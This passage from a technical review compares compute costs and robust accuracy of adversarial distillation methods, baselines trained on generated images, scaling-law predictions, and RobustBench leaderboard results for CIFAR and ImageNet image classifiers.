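| AdaAD, PGD teacher trained in full | 8 | 8 | 7.3 | 23.3 |

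AdaAD requires the most compute because every step of its attack passes through the teacher as well as the student. Methods that train the teacher alongside the student require much less. ADR adds only a few percent to training time. PeerAiD's peer learns from images made by attacking the student, so it needs no attack of its own and should add one or two units of compute instead of eight.

These figures are approximate. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as one without, whereas counting one unit per attack step would give 11 times. The estimate is probably lower because an attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. The table also leaves out the compute used for tuning. Maroto and colleagues chose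 a stopping epoch and label weight for each kind of teacher, and each extra student trained to find these settings takes another 8 units.

### Baselines with the same budget

If distillation takes 16 units of compute, the fair comparison is with the best model that 16 units can produce without a teacher. The main AKD tables omit two candidates for that model. One is the same network trained for twice as long, with weight averaging and a checkpoint chosen on separate images to limit overfitting. The other is a network about twice as large, though it also takes twice as much compute to run after training.

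Results from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, give a rough idea of how much the extra compute would improve robustness. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 together with a million generated images. Doubling the training from 400 epochs to 800, with a larger batch size, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 63.96%. The standard deviation over five repetitions of the shorter run was 0.12 points, so this small gain is probably real. A WideResNet-70-16, with more than seven times as many parameters, reached 65.54% in 400 epochs. If every doubling in size helps equally, each adds about 0.8 points.

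For a network like this, doubling the compute without a teacher raises robustness by less than a point. AKD gained three points over its own teacher, which had also trained on generated images, but only half a point over the original recipe. It is clearly better than the alternatives only if the three-point gain holds against a stronger baseline.

Weight averaging, by contrast, costs almost nothing, and ADR still adds about a point of robustness to a ResNet-18 trained that way.

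### Free teachers and smaller students

Downloading a robust teacher instead of training one cuts the total to about 8.3 units, but the student has to outperform that teacher, which can be hard. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, with 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. It was trained on 100 million generated images, and its robust accuracy is more than five percentage points higher than that of any ResNet-18 student in the experiments above.

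An already trained public model also isn't necessarily a good teacher. Lee and Chung propose a test for choosing between public models, but it requires adversarially training one network, which takes up to 8 units. That network can also serve as the baseline.

When distillation produces a smaller model, the computation saved after deployment can offset the extra training. Suppose a robust teacher already exists and each of its predictions takes four times as much computation as the student's. Training the student takes 8 units of computation, and querying the teacher takes another 1.3. With 50 epochs on CIFAR's 50,000 training images, one unit is equivalent to about 7.5 million forward passes through the student, so the total is about 70 million passes. The student saves three passes per prediction, which offsets its training after about 23 million predictions. A student the same size as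 its teacher saves no computation per prediction, so it never offsets its training this way.

### More and better images

Generated images have raised robustness much more than equal-size teachers have. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023), Rebuffi and colleagues' best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data was 60.07%, from a WideResNet-70-16 trained with stronger augmentation. Their network of the same size reached 64.20% with a million generated images. Huang's better architecture reached 61.10% without extra data and with little more than half as many parameters.

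Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues but took their images from EDM, a newer diffusion model. The first two rows of this table use images from the older kind of model, and the others use images from EDM.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 1 million | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
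| WideResNet-28-10 (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021) | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training on one million of the better images gave as much robustness as training on 100 million of the older ones. It also took a fifth as many epochs and gave 3.6 points more clean accuracy. Longer training also helps more when there are new images to train on. Increasing training from 800 to 2,400 epochs and the number of images from one million to 20 million added 3.4 points of robustness.

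The gains on CIFAR-100 were even larger. Replacing the older images with 50 million from EDM raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 62.41% to 72.58% and its robust accuracy from 32.06% to 38.83%. On TinyImageNet, a million generated images raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet gave 65.19% clean and 31.30% robust accuracy, but that generator had learned from many real photographs outside TinyImageNet.

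Generated images don't lengthen an epoch, because Wang and colleagues still train on 50,000 images per epoch. In the million-image runs, 35,000 of those are generated. These comparisons leave out the compute needed to train the diffusion model and generate the images.

Wang and colleagues also found that EDM's images eliminated robust overfitting, which leaves less for an equal-size teacher to contribute.

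### Pseudo-labels are a kind of teaching

Rebuffi and colleagues' diffusion model could not generate an image of a requested class, so its output needed labels from a classifier. Unlabelled photographs added to the training set also need labels. The usual solution is a pseudo-label, the class to which another network assigns the highest probability. That network is often trained conventionally and has no robustness. Many robust models supposedly trained without a teacher have therefore learned from another network's predictions.

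A hard pseudo-label contains only the class a network predicts, not its confidence or its ranking of the other classes. The network that supplies the label does not have to be robust, just as LTD's teachers, which are trained on clean data, do not.

Wang and colleagues' recipe no longer needs a classifier to label images, because EDM generates images of a requested class. For the million-image CIFAR sets, they still used a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 to score five million generated images, and kept the best fifth of each class. This may have removed ambiguous images, whose labels an attack is most likely to make wrong. They did not filter the larger sets, which gave the best results, so neither pseudo-labels nor filtering is essential.

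No study appears to compare hard and soft labels directly on the same generated images. The AKD experiment with WideResNet-28 comes closest, but its weak baseline makes the result hard to interpret. Wu, Wang and Chen trained ADR with additional data and claim that it still outperforms other methods, but they compared it with other groups' networks from RobustBench, so the labels were not the only difference. One could settle the question by running Wang and colleagues' recipe twice, once with the requested class as the label and once with probabilities from an equal-size teacher.

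### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. With perfectly realistic images, their main formula is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second. Neither changes *E*. For less realistic images, *B* and *E* are larger.

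Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between them. According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a 79-million-parameter WideResNet-82-8 on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. With more compute, their WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.71%.

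The formula also predicts that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it is trained on about 2.2 times as many images, which takes only about 10% more compute. People who want a small robust model could therefore train it this way instead of distilling a large one, provided they have plenty of generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this only on wide residual networks and CIFAR-10, so it may not apply to other architectures or datasets.

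However, scale alone will not solve the problem. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the high-end processors available in 2024.

Part of the remaining error comes from the attacks themselves. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model got wrong. Based on these classifications, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%. This estimate relies on only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

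Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training also create invalid images. A one-hot label is wrong for such an image, which supports the label-noise argument for soft targets.

### The current leaderboard

As of April 2026, the WideResNet-94-16 leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to this model raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but attacks adapted to that operation reduce it to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the modified model second. On the CIFAR-100 list, Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 is first, with 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. Its MeanSparse version is again second, because adapted attacks reduce its robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

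Neither leading recipe uses a separate teacher, but both include methods that overlap with distillation. They use weight averaging and TRADES, which Zi and colleagues describe as a network teaching itself, and Bartoldson and colleagues also use label smoothing.

Methods with a clean-trained teacher rank much lower. This table gives the highest-ranked entry for each of three such methods, with its rank, clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

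| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Helper-based training | 21st: 91.47% / 62.83% | 29th: 61.50% / 28.88% |
| LTD | 41st: 86.03% / 57.71% | 24th: 64.07% / 30.59% |
| LBGAT | 63rd: 88.70% / 53.57% | 19th: 62.99% / 31.20% |

These ranks mostly reflect data and network size. Among WideResNet-34-10s trained without extra or generated images, the best CIFAR-10 entry has 58.04% robust accuracy and LTD has 56.94%. On CIFAR-100, the best entry has 32.52% and LBGAT has 31.20%. Training with a teacher is therefore competitive with the best methods at equal network size, but does not outperform them.

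The list also gives some idea of how much a teacher adds when training already uses generated images. With a million generated images, a PreActResNet-18 reached 83.53% clean and 56.66% robust accuracy under Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe, and 86.86% and 57.09% with helper-based training. For a WideResNet-28-10, helper-based training was ahead by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 in robust accuracy. The two recipes differ in other ways too, but the gains are mainly in clean accuracy, as in earlier results with clean-trained teachers.

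Neither list includes ARD, RSLAD, ADR or PeerAiD, or any entry from after 2024, so a method's low rank or absence is weak evidence against distillation. PeerAiD would do well among ResNet-18s trained without generated images. On CIFAR-10, its student roughly matches a listed ResNet-18 trained with stronger augmentation, which has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, the listed network's clean accuracy is six points higher than the PeerAiD student's, and its robust accuracy is slightly higher.

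On ImageNet, the best RobustBench models had just under 60% robust accuracy in mid-2024, compared with 42.08% for LTD's best student. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, attributes some recent progress to larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme also significantly affected robustness. The most notable change replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions.
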